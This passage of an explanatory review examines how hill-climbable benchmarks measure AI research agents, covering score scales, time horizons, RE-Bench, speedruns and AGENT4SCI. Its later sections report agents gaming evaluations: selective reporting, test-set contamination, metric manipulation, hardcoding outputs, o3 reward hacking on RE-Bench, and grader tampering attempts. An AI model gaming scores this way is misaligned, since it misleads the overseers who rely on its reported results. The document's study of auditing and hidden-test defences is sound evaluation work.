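Losses look small because the baseline is low on the scoring scale. On a task about predicting which answers people prefer, the baseline accuracy was 74.9%, which scored 0.1. At one setting, Claude Opus 5 reached 77.1%, 2.2 percentage points above the baseline, and its score rose by 0.079 to 0.179. At another setting, its accuracy was 64.4%, 10.5 points below the baseline, but its score fell by only 0.042 to 0.058.

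One task uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The agent has to remove about 70% of a model's weights while keeping perplexity low. The original code gives 53.4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. If an agent reaches 16.2, linear normalisation gives (53.4 − 16.2) / (53.4 − 1) = 71% of the distance to the optimum. But perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so Chi and colleagues take its logarithm. The error falls from log 53.4 = 3.98 to log 16.2 = 2.79, which is 30% of the distance to zero. The logarithm makes sense here because another of the ten tasks already reports its error in logarithmic form, but runtimes have no such natural counterpart.

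Chi and colleagues tested six AI systems, most at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, meaning that the agent made the algorithm worse or returned no usable model.

A language model then classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 141 altered only how the training run went, for example its length or learning rate. The other 122 altered how the model being trained learns, for example the loss it minimises or the data it uses. The submissions that altered the learning method scored 0.226 on average, and the rest scored 0.126. Stronger systems altered the learning method more often, so this difference doesn't show that altering it caused the higher scores. From the lowest reasoning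 effort level to the highest, the share of submissions that altered the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Chi and colleagues conclude that even the best system closed less than a fifth of the distance from the existing algorithm to the optimum. That fraction depends heavily on where they put the optimum. For this task they set it at a perplexity of 1, which is out of reach because no model can predict ordinary text with certainty. The best result was a perplexity of 13.0, which scores 0.42. If the optimum were 10 instead, the same result would score 0.86.

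A single task can also strongly affect the average. The highest-scoring configuration averaged 0.288, including a perfect 1.0 on a task where a model learns to solve box-pushing puzzles. Agents with perfect scores on that task had trained the model to imitate optimal solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Without that task, the configuration's average would be 0.21.

### Cutting scores at a threshold

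To calculate time horizons, METR converts continuous scores to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. On HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, the threshold is the target score that human participants were trying to reach. Kwa and colleagues explain that the same target determines which human attempts count as successful. On RE-Bench, the threshold is a human average, so about half of the human runs used to calculate it would fail if their scores are spread evenly around it.

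Scoring against a threshold can make a modest improvement in average score look like a large jump in pass rate. Suppose an agent's scores on a task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.60. If its average rises from 0.52 to 0.68, its pass rate rises from about 5% to 95%. A further rise from 0.68 to 0.90 adds only about 5 percentage points.

This may explain part of the jump in the time horizon between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. These pass rates don't show how much the underlying scores improved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks in the suite, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

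The long-term trend seems less sensitive to thresholds. Kwa and colleagues also tried continuous scoring, and OpenAI's o3 was still above the trend since 2019.

### Equal steps and equal gains

All these formulas set the ends of a scale, but they don't establish that equal steps along it represent equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but calling them 50% better would be absurd. The ranking holds as long as higher capability generally produces higher scores. Claims about the size of gains, such as "progress is accelerating" or "this was a big leap", require a much tighter relationship between score and capability.

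Statistical models don't remove the problem, according to Lewis. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, using the formula

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic curve. With a = 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. These sizes come from the shape of the curve, which Epoch chose by convention. A straight line with cut-off ends fits the data about equally well, and would give different sizes. Elo ratings, which come from chess, do have equal units, since 100 extra points multiply the odds of winning by the same amount against any opponent. But those are units of winning, and a model that nearly always beats another at a coding contest isn't necessarily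 a thousand times better at coding.

Lewis applies the same argument to time horizons. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a score about 6 percentage points higher on METR's task suite, so the same step is a gain of about 8 points.

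Lewis suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder, which would make steady gains in ability look exponential when measured in human time. This is plausible, but Lewis accepts that it doesn't settle which scale is right. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so there is some case for treating an AI as twice as productive if it can do tasks that take people twice as long. Lewis replies that economic effects have followed the time horizon only loosely.

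Lewis is right that changing the scale doesn't change the order of two agents on a single task. But it can change their order when scores are averaged across tasks. In the runtime example, switching scales doesn't change which agent did better on any program, but it does change the overall winner. A benchmark average therefore needs a defensible scale even if the evaluator only wants to know which agent is better.

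### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's time horizons also depend on an assumption about scale. By fitting a logistic curve, METR assumes that the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), fall linearly with the logarithm of human time. As a result, a strictly better record can produce a shorter horizon. When METR edited Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

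Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here t is human time, α is the AI's ability, β is a slope shared by all the AIs, and f is a smooth curve that never falls as t increases. The curve converts human time into difficulty for AI, and its shape is determined by the data. In the fitted curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

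Their second model also accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been predicted once. Both models scored better on average than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the estimates for these AIs moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The fitted curves for the strongest AIs barely changed. The reanalysis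 therefore changes the estimated gains between earlier AIs more than the estimates for recent ones, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into human time. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's plot may therefore measure ability on its task suite better than it measures the length of task an AI can complete. This gives some support to Lewis, who noticed that the horizons closely follow the raw share of tasks passed. But α doesn't provide the equal units Lewis is looking for, because it measures the log-odds of success on these particular tasks.

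The curve also can't safely be extended beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the same pattern. Difficulty might level off again or rise sharply. For other kinds of work, human time may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and that another group found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An employer could not safely use a time horizon to decide which tasks of these kinds to hand over to AI.

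## Experiments that measure how far agents raise a score

An evaluator can give an agent a starting solution and a budget, then measure how far the agent raises the score. The size of the budget can determine who scores higher. In an early comparison, AI agents scored well above human experts when both had two hours, but slightly below them when both had eight.

### Agents against experts in 2024

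*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares people and agents on seven machine learning engineering tasks under the same conditions. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). Another is to fine-tune GPT-2, a small, old language model, to answer questions. Both groups got a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score their progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution, so the tasks were hard but feasible.

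The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32 hours are a total over separate attempts, and only the best attempt counts. For the experts, this means the best of four eight-hour attempts. An agent can divide the same total into many short runs. This suited the agents, which submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

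Rare successes are enough when an agent can make many attempts. If one half-hour run in 20 produces an excellent solution, four runs will include at least one about 19% of the time, and 64 runs will include one about 96% of the time. Picking the best of 64 runs takes almost no effort when a program scores them, but someone picking the best of 64 legal memos would have to read them all and might still choose the wrong one. Some of an agent's success on these tasks therefore depends on automatic scoring and wouldn't carry over to work without it.

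Wijk and colleagues point out that their tasks are smaller than real ones, with clearer objectives and faster feedback, so the results may overstate how well agents would do in real research engineering. But running an agent costs far less than paying an expert, so comparing them at equal hours may understate what agents can do for the same money.

### Newer agents and longer runs

Agents have since caught up on these tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 showed with high pass rates on four of them. Some evaluators now use speedruns instead, where people have already competed to set a record. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible.

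Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps rather than time. Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access. To claim a record, it had to train the model eight times from random starting points that it could not change. According to Prime Intellect, the average error had to be below 3.27859 rather than the nominal target of 3.28. This margin makes it harder to set a record by luck.

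The published figures imply a starting score of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. On that scale, some of the results were:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Agent time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 |

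In 2024, agents gained less than experts from extra hours. Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day, so at least one recent model can keep improving over a long run. The final ranking is hard to interpret because the models ran for different lengths of time. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished behind it, and Opus 4.8 ran for a day longer. The human record is also hard to compare with the agents' results, because it doesn't show what one expert could do in the same number of days.

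The table is also out of date. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on its restricted version of the speedrun and on information from Anthropic.

A strong starting solution makes a task much harder. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), the research group Fulcrum asked three models to reduce the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The fastest known program took 1.98 seconds on one GPU. In five runs, Fable 5 got this down to 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6% after Fulcrum removed the effects of evaluation gaming.

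Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve the record program, so Fulcrum gave them an older one that took 2.59 seconds. The two models improved it by about 23% on the uncorrected timer. Most of that gain came from shortening the training schedule, which Fulcrum had lengthened beforehand so that the program would reliably reach 94%. Fable 5's improvement on the same timer was 22.0%. The raw percentages made the three models look equally good, although only Fable 5 had beaten the record.

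### From score curves to a speed-up

The agents in these experiments worked alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a hill-climbable task to measure how much faster people work with a newer model. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active human time to reduce the runtime of the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further.

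Turning the results into a speed-up takes three steps:

1. For each group, plot the runtime it has reached against the hours of human work so far.
2. Read off the runtime that the Opus 4.6 group had reached after eight hours.
3. Find the point at which the Fable 5 group reached the same runtime, and divide eight hours by that time.

The group using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level of performance that the group using Opus 4.6 reached in 8 hours, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast up to that level.

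This method largely avoids the problem of choosing a scale. Replacing runtimes with their logarithms would stretch or squeeze the curves vertically without changing the hour at which one curve reaches a given level. The scale matters only when the evaluator averages the participants within a group. The method also gives its answer in hours, which are easier to interpret than points on a normalised scale.

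The drawback is that the speed-up can be very sensitive to small errors where the curves are nearly flat. For example, say the Opus 4.6 group ends at a runtime of 40 minutes, and the Fable 5 group reaches that runtime after 4.4 hours, while improving by two minutes per hour. If the true endpoint of the Opus 4.6 group were 5% lower, at 38 minutes, the Fable 5 group would need 5.4 hours to match it, and the speed-up would be 1.5. If the endpoint were 5% higher, at 42 minutes, the speed-up would be 2.4. A confidence interval for the speed-up therefore has to allow for errors in both curves.

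Comparing two models also avoids a recruitment problem that arises when comparing AI with no AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that many software developers declined to join a METR experiment because they did not want to work without AI. They think this probably made the measured benefit of AI too small. Few people would refuse to take part because they might get Opus 4.6 instead of Fable 5, but this comparison doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working unaided. Becker, Rush and colleagues also found time records unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

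The larger limitation is that the experiment used only one task. Random assignment helps balance the two groups, and more participants would make the 1.8 more precise for this script, but neither would show whether Fable 5 has the same advantage on other work. Speeding up a script is close to an ideal hill-climbable task. If such tasks fill 30% of a researcher's hours and the newer model makes no difference to the other 70%, the researcher's overall speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1.8), or about 1.15. The 1.8 is also based only on active human time, not on how long the agents ran or how much computing power they used.

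### Twenty scientific benchmarks

A wider range of tasks gives better evidence of how general an agent's abilities are. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on AGENT4SCI, their collection of 20 published benchmarks from 11 scientific fields. The tasks include forecasting carbon, finding dead trees in images and designing RNA molecules. On each benchmark, the agent starts from the best published model and tries to improve its score.

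The collection covers many subjects, but Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent can improve step by step. They accepted 10 of 497 candidate benchmarks from one large conference track. They rejected many of the others because they weren't about science, so the 2% acceptance rate doesn't measure how much of science is hill-climbable. It does mean that the results apply to a carefully chosen group of tasks.

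The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, all of which now have stronger successors. Each had eight GPUs, 12 hours and a short instruction to improve the stated score. After agents gamed several tasks in a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues withheld the final test data from the agents and had other agents audit every run.

On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the best published score. Opus 4.6 improved the score by 10.4% on average, Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini by 6.8% and Codex by 4.4%. Zhong and colleagues don't treat these averages as a ranking, because results vary from run to run.

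The finding that at least one of the four agents beat the baseline on every benchmark is weak evidence that agents raise scores. If the agents had no effect and each score was equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, at least one of the four would beat it 15 times out of 16 on a single benchmark, and about 28% of the time on all 20. The results for Opus 4.6 alone are much stronger evidence. It beat the baseline on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, and an agent with no effect would beat it on at least 18 about once in 5,000 tries.

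Opus 4.6 gained 64.4% on PFDelta, a benchmark about electricity grids, and 46.4% on Mars-Bench, which is about images of Mars. These two gains make up about half of its total improvement. Without these two benchmarks, its average gain would be 5.4%. The percentages also measure different things. On a benchmark about sharpening microscope images, Opus 4.6 gained only 0.9%, but the score there is in decibels, a logarithmic unit, and the gain corresponds to roughly 6% less squared error.

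### Mostly routine tuning

Zhong and colleagues then examined how the agents achieved these gains. Most of the changes were standard machine learning practice, such as adjusting the learning rate, making the network larger or replacing it with a better known one. They list tuning of training settings as a strategy in 56% of the Opus 4.6 runs and changes to the network architecture in 44%. Tuning was also the most common strategy for Codex, at 44%. Ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare for all three agents they analysed.

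The improvement on Mars-Bench is typical. One of its tasks is to find cone-shaped landforms, and Opus 4.6 raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the original object detector with another well-known one. The gain is useful, but it required knowledge of object detectors rather than of Mars.

The agents also worked differently. Opus 4.6 checked its results throughout the 12 hours and used each round of experiments to plan the next. Codex was active for only about an hour. It wrote a script that ran more than a hundred experiments, then waited for it to finish without analysing any results along the way, although the task allowed constant feedback. Zhong and colleagues think this difference helps explain Codex's lower average.

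Even the agents that used feedback tended to narrow their search too early and get stuck in a local optimum. They began with varied ideas, but once something worked, they often spent the remaining hours refining it. In one pattern, an agent found within the first hour that a certain activation function helped, then spent most of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it. The agents also judged novelty poorly. Claude repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough. GPUs often sat idle during the runs.

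To counter these habits, Zhong and colleagues wrote three short guidance documents. One told the agent to read the literature before starting and to act as a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on routine tuning. Another explained how to run experiments in parallel and keep the GPUs busy. The third was an hourly checklist that had the agent consider whether it was still trying anything an expert in the field would find interesting.

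With this guidance, the average improvement by Opus 4.6 rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and that of Codex from 4.4% to 8.1%. The effect varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 with guidance | Codex | Codex with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | 64.4% | 91.0% | 4.6% | −12.8% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4% | 61.4% | 7.6% | 42.7% |
| CarbonGlobe (carbon forecasts) | 14.7% | 35.3% | −1.3% | 17.9% |
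| LITHOS (minerals in images) | −3.8% | 7.0% | 4.8% | −10.0% |
| ProteinGym (changes to proteins) | 0.3% | 0.4% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 20 | 10.4% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 8.1% |

Opus 4.6 did better with guidance on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, but its median improvement rose only from about 5.6% to 8.5%. A handful of large gains account for most of the rise in the average. Zhong and colleagues also tested the guidance on the same benchmarks where they had noticed the bad habits, so it might help less on new ones. Still, a few pages of advice nearly doubled the average without any change to the model. A score on such a task measures the model together with its instructions, so a low score may partly reflect poor instructions.

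More recent models may need less prompting to find useful ideas. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, Fable 5 trained the image classifier first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on slightly larger ones, and used the full 32 by 32 only at the end, so the early training steps took much less compute. The technique is common in speedruns on a larger image dataset, but according to Fulcrum, no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. Four of the five Fable 5 runs included some form of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 considered the idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 dropped it because it wrongly believed existing programs already did this.

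### PFDelta step by step

The largest gain in AGENT4SCI came from a problem in electrical engineering. A grid operator knows roughly how much power each generator supplies and each town uses, and needs to work out the voltages throughout the grid. By Kirchhoff's laws, the power flowing into each point must equal the power flowing out, but predicted voltages can break this rule. If a town uses 50 megawatts and the predicted voltages would deliver only 47, the imbalance is 3 megawatts. The benchmark's score, called power-balance loss, measures these imbalances across the grid, and lower is better.

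The published model is a neural network that learns mainly by imitating known solutions. Its average loss is 0.39. A low imitation error doesn't guarantee a low imbalance, because small errors in voltage can produce large errors in power.

Without guidance, Opus 4.6 made three changes. It added a squared imbalance term to the training objective, so that training directly targeted what the benchmark measures. The other two changes were ordinary tuning. It raised the weight on imitating the known solutions from 0.1 to 0.3 and changed how the learning rate rises and falls during training. Together, the three changes reduced the loss to 0.14, an improvement of 64.4%.

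With guidance, Opus 4.6 used more of the physics. It made the power imbalance the main training objective, because the imbalance can be calculated from Kirchhoff's laws and the network can therefore learn without known solutions. It also added a step that adjusts the network's predicted voltages until the power almost balances. The loss fell to 0.04, 91.0% below the published result.

Codex with the same guidance finished at 0.44, worse than the model it had started from. In a separate three-day run on a harder version of the problem, Codex reached a nearly perfect solution. The score under the 12-hour limit may therefore understate what Codex can do, though one long run on a different version isn't enough to be sure.

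### Feedback against fresh attempts

Over a long run, an agent's score can rise both because the agent learns from its earlier results and because it makes many attempts and keeps the best. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these effects. It tested 19 models on 20 machine learning tasks from the contest site Kaggle and ten combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. In one condition, the model saw its earlier solutions with their scores and error messages, while in the other it generated solutions without seeing the earlier ones.

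GPT-4o did better with feedback than without it on 13 of 20 machine learning tasks after five attempts, and on 18 of 20 after 20 attempts. Chance could easily explain 13 wins, since a fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 13 times in 13% of cases, but it could not easily explain 18. Across the ten leading models in the study, results were better with feedback in 69% of comparisons after 20 attempts.

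Small models benefited less from feedback. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest one tested, did better with feedback on eight tasks after five attempts but on only six after 20. The longer history seems to have confused it. Easy and frequent checking therefore doesn't help a model that can't interpret the results.

Feedback made much less difference on the combinatorial problems, where the ten leading models won only 56% of the comparisons. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and an expert method scores 1, GPT-4o reached 0.47 with feedback and 0.54 without it. In one of these problems, the model must find a closed route that visits each point of a network exactly once. When a route had a broken link, a person would usually repair that link, but the models often discarded the whole route. The error messages were also less useful than a score, because knowing that a route visits one point twice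 isn't enough to identify which change would fix it.

This fits the second condition for a hill-climbable task, that the agent should rarely have to discard a partly working solution. But Li and colleagues required the models to write out each route without running code. A current agent would probably write a search program to test millions of small repairs. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also fairly old. The weak results on combinatorial problems are therefore poor evidence of what agents with tools can now do.

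### Choosing what to improve

In all these experiments, someone other than the agent chose the measure beforehand. This makes it possible to compare how far different agents get on the same task with the same budget, which is hard to do for most research. But the agent gets no credit for noticing that the measure leaves out something important.

The neural networks in PFDelta are attractive mainly because they can solve the grid equations faster than the conventional programs engineers already have, which work by repeated adjustment. The step that Opus 4.6 added also works by repeated adjustment, and the loss doesn't include its computing time. The result is a better tool if the step is quick, but if it takes as long as a conventional program, the network has lost much of its purpose even though its score has improved by 91%. An engineer would want to see both the loss and the running time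 before deciding whether to use it.

METR's participants did not have to decide whether the fine-tuning script was worth speeding up, or whether a different experiment would have made it unnecessary. A researcher who chose the wrong script could spend a day achieving a 1.8-fold speed-up that was of no use.

Setting up a good measure also takes work, and Fulcrum expects that work to grow as tasks become more complex. It concludes that models can already advance the state of the art in small, well-defined areas of AI research, but would struggle to run a project as large as training a leading model from start to finish. METR (2026) went beyond a single speedrun and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one based on rated conceptual arguments. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI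 research and development.

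## Checks of the score against hidden tests and human reviewers

A score can rise without a matching improvement in the work. Suppose an agent has to improve a program that reads invoices, and the share of test invoices it reads correctly goes from 60% to 90%. The agent may have interfered with the scoring, which is evaluation gaming. It may have improved the program only on the invoices it could see, which is fitting to the visible cases. Or the program may read 90% of all invoices correctly, but its code may have become so tangled that nobody can maintain it, which the checker didn't measure. Evaluators can look for gaming by reviewing what the agent did, and for fitting by scoring the result on hidden cases. To find unmeasured faults, they usually have to ask the people who would use the work.

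### Evaluation gaming

Zhong and colleagues ran into gaming in the pilot study for AGENT4SCI, their collection of scientific benchmarks. They gave an agent 12 tasks from five published benchmarks, with the original code and data, and asked it to improve the reported score. The agent severely gamed 5 of the 12 tasks, in one or more of four ways:

- Selective reporting: the agent reports a score from only a favourable part of the test set.
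- Test-set contamination: the agent uses information from the test data to develop or choose its model.
- Metric manipulation: the agent changes how the score is calculated.
- Hardcoding: the agent submits fixed outputs in place of real predictions.

Zhong and colleagues point out that all of this can happen without bad intent. Research code often lacks a clear definition of the metric or a fixed split between training and test data, so an agent that tries hard to raise its score can break a rule that nobody has stated. Human researchers do this too. The published method for CarbonGlobe, the carbon forecasting benchmark, used the test set to choose between versions of its model. When Zhong and colleagues set aside other data for that choice, the model's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, partly because it then had 10% less training data. That increase of about 6% is as large as the median gain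 Opus 4.6 later made across the 20 benchmarks.

To fix this, they took the scoring away from the agent. They first rebuilt each task with fixed data splits and checked that it reproduced the published result. They then divided every run between three agents. The first improves the model in an environment that contains no test data. The second runs the submitted model on the test data in a separate environment, using the standard scoring script. The third audits the run by reading the logs of both agents and comparing the submitted code with the original paper's rules. The auditor flagged no gaming in 80 runs. If it catches every case, the true rate of gaming is probably below 4%.

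The default auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the agents under audit. To check for favouritism, Zhong and colleagues had three models from different companies re-audit half of the runs. All 120 verdicts were clean. The researchers also gave the same auditors the five pilot runs with known gaming. Each auditor caught all five, and the researchers confirmed the 15 reports by hand. They also read 15 reports on clean runs and agreed with every one.

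The known cases are the most informative part of this test, but there were only five, and an auditor that catches 80% of cases would catch all five about a third of the time. The five were also severe, and Zhong and colleagues accept that they may have missed subtler behaviour, such as an agent interpreting its instructions in whatever way raises its score. Agreement among the three auditors doesn't rule out a shared blind spot. Even so, the drop from 5 of 12 to 0 of 80 is far too large to be chance. It's unclear how much of it came from hiding the test data and how much from clearer tasks or the explicit rule against cheating.

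Access to the scoring program also seemed to matter in earlier evaluations. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on METR's HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, gaming was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs, and o3 did it in every run of one task. METR thinks this may be because agents on RE-Bench could read the entire scoring function, although the tasks were also harder and the agent software was different. Free access to the score makes a task easy to climb, so the most hill-climbable tasks may also be the most exposed to gaming.

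Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. Human participants had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had gamed a task in a similar way.

Reported rates of gaming are minimums, since evaluators can only count what they find. METR compared two ways of finding it in runs by an older model, inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. Inspecting high scores found three cases and the language model found four, including two that both methods found. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which would mean that both missed one case. With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough.

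More recent agents still try to game evaluations, but they rarely succeed when they can't alter the scoring. Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) on OWE-Bench, a set of long engineering tasks. Only eight attempts earned any points, and removing those points lowered any model's average by at most 0.13 points. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader ran separately from the agent's workspace and used its own clean copy of the checking code.

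*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, reports at least one attempt to game the checker on 15 of 20 audited tasks, though none earned a reward. These attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Gaming a badly protected checker can therefore take far fewer tokens than doing the work.

### Fitting to the visible cases

An agent can fit to the visible cases without doing anything dishonest. Suppose it tries 100 equally good versions of a program and measures each one on a small set of cases, with a typical error of 2 points. The version with the highest score will seem about 5 points better than it is, because the agent chose the luckiest of 100 measurements. Using four times as many visible cases would halve this overestimate.

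More test cases of the same kind don't help if the hidden tests require something new. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an honest agent that misunderstood how two features interact would produce the same gap.

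OWE-Bench, released in November 2026, measures fitting across a wider range of engineering. Fourteen models attempted each of its 26 tasks eight times. On 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues used the same rule to score the final submissions on the cases available to the agent and on hidden ones. Submissions scored 18 points higher on the visible cases (95% confidence interval 16 to 19) on the benchmark's normalised 0-to-100 scale.

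In one task, the agent writes a program that turns engineering drawings into 3D models of the parts. Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt perfectly rebuilt both example parts shown in the paper. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange. It scored 0 for a bracket because it built a short, straight block instead of a leaning upright.

The size of the gap depends on how the visible cases relate to the hidden ones:

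| Visible cases | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 10.6 |
| Supplied to the agent with their answers | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 |

Two tasks that require a model to work on new machines or in new regions have gaps of 67 to 70 points. Without them, the last figure in the table falls to 9.0 and the overall average to 12. On the task with new machines, every submission scored perfectly on the visible data, so the agent could not tell good versions from bad ones.

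Cole and colleagues' choice of tasks probably enlarges the average gap. They rejected tasks on which leading agents already scored well, and agents score badly on hidden cases partly because their work fails to carry over. On ordinary engineering work, the gap could be much smaller than 18 points.

Visible scores were much better for comparing models than for predicting how well their work would perform. They ranked the 14 models in almost the same order as the hidden scores did (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order). The exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which had a 35-point gap between its visible and hidden scores and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on visible scores. Visible scores also helped in choosing among a model's own attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score out of eight gained 6.4 points over picking at random, about half the gain from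 picking the one with the best hidden score. On software tasks, this method achieved only a third of the possible gain, because one in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

When asked to forecast their scores on the hidden cases, the models overestimated by 21 points on average. They predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between visible and hidden cases.

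More checking did not help either. Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on two tasks, and told some of them to test every change on the provided cases and keep only real improvements. These agents left their work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better (difference −0.1 points, confidence interval −1.8 to 1.7). When the extra hour made the work worse, the visible score stayed level or rose nearly nine times out of ten. Repeated checks on the provided cases could not reveal faults that appear only on other cases.

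### Tests that agents write themselves

Most real projects don't come with a scoring program, so an agent has to write its own tests to hill-climb. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works. Agents had to build a second AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder could question a simulated customer, write its own tests and use them to improve the second agent. Srivastava and colleagues then scored the second agent on cases the builder had never seen.

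In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the product reached a nearly perfect score on the builder's own tests. In 26 builds it scored at least 99% on the first try, which left the builder little or nothing to improve. Yet the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged only 59.1% on the hidden cases, counting the worst of three builds for each case.

The tests had a median of only 7.5 cases. A product that handles 80% of cases correctly would pass all of eight random cases about 17% of the time. The builders also missed requirements, with even the best model learning only 65% of what the customer wanted, compared with 83% for human participants, who could use an AI assistant. An agent is unlikely to write a test for a requirement it never learned about, such as a refund rule.

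Srivastava and colleagues followed 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 to see whether improvement on the builder's own tests carried over to the hidden score. The builder's grade rose by 16.9 points on average, but the hidden score rose by only 3.2. In the one invoice-checking build, the builder's grade rose by 54.9 points and the hidden score did not change. The comparison covers one model and leaves out the eight builds whose own tests had no room for improvement from the start.

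The score on the builder's tests tended to move in the same direction as the hidden score. Both scores changed in 11 of the 24 rounds of improvement, and they rose or fell together in 10 of those. In another six rounds, the builder's score rose while the hidden score stayed the same.

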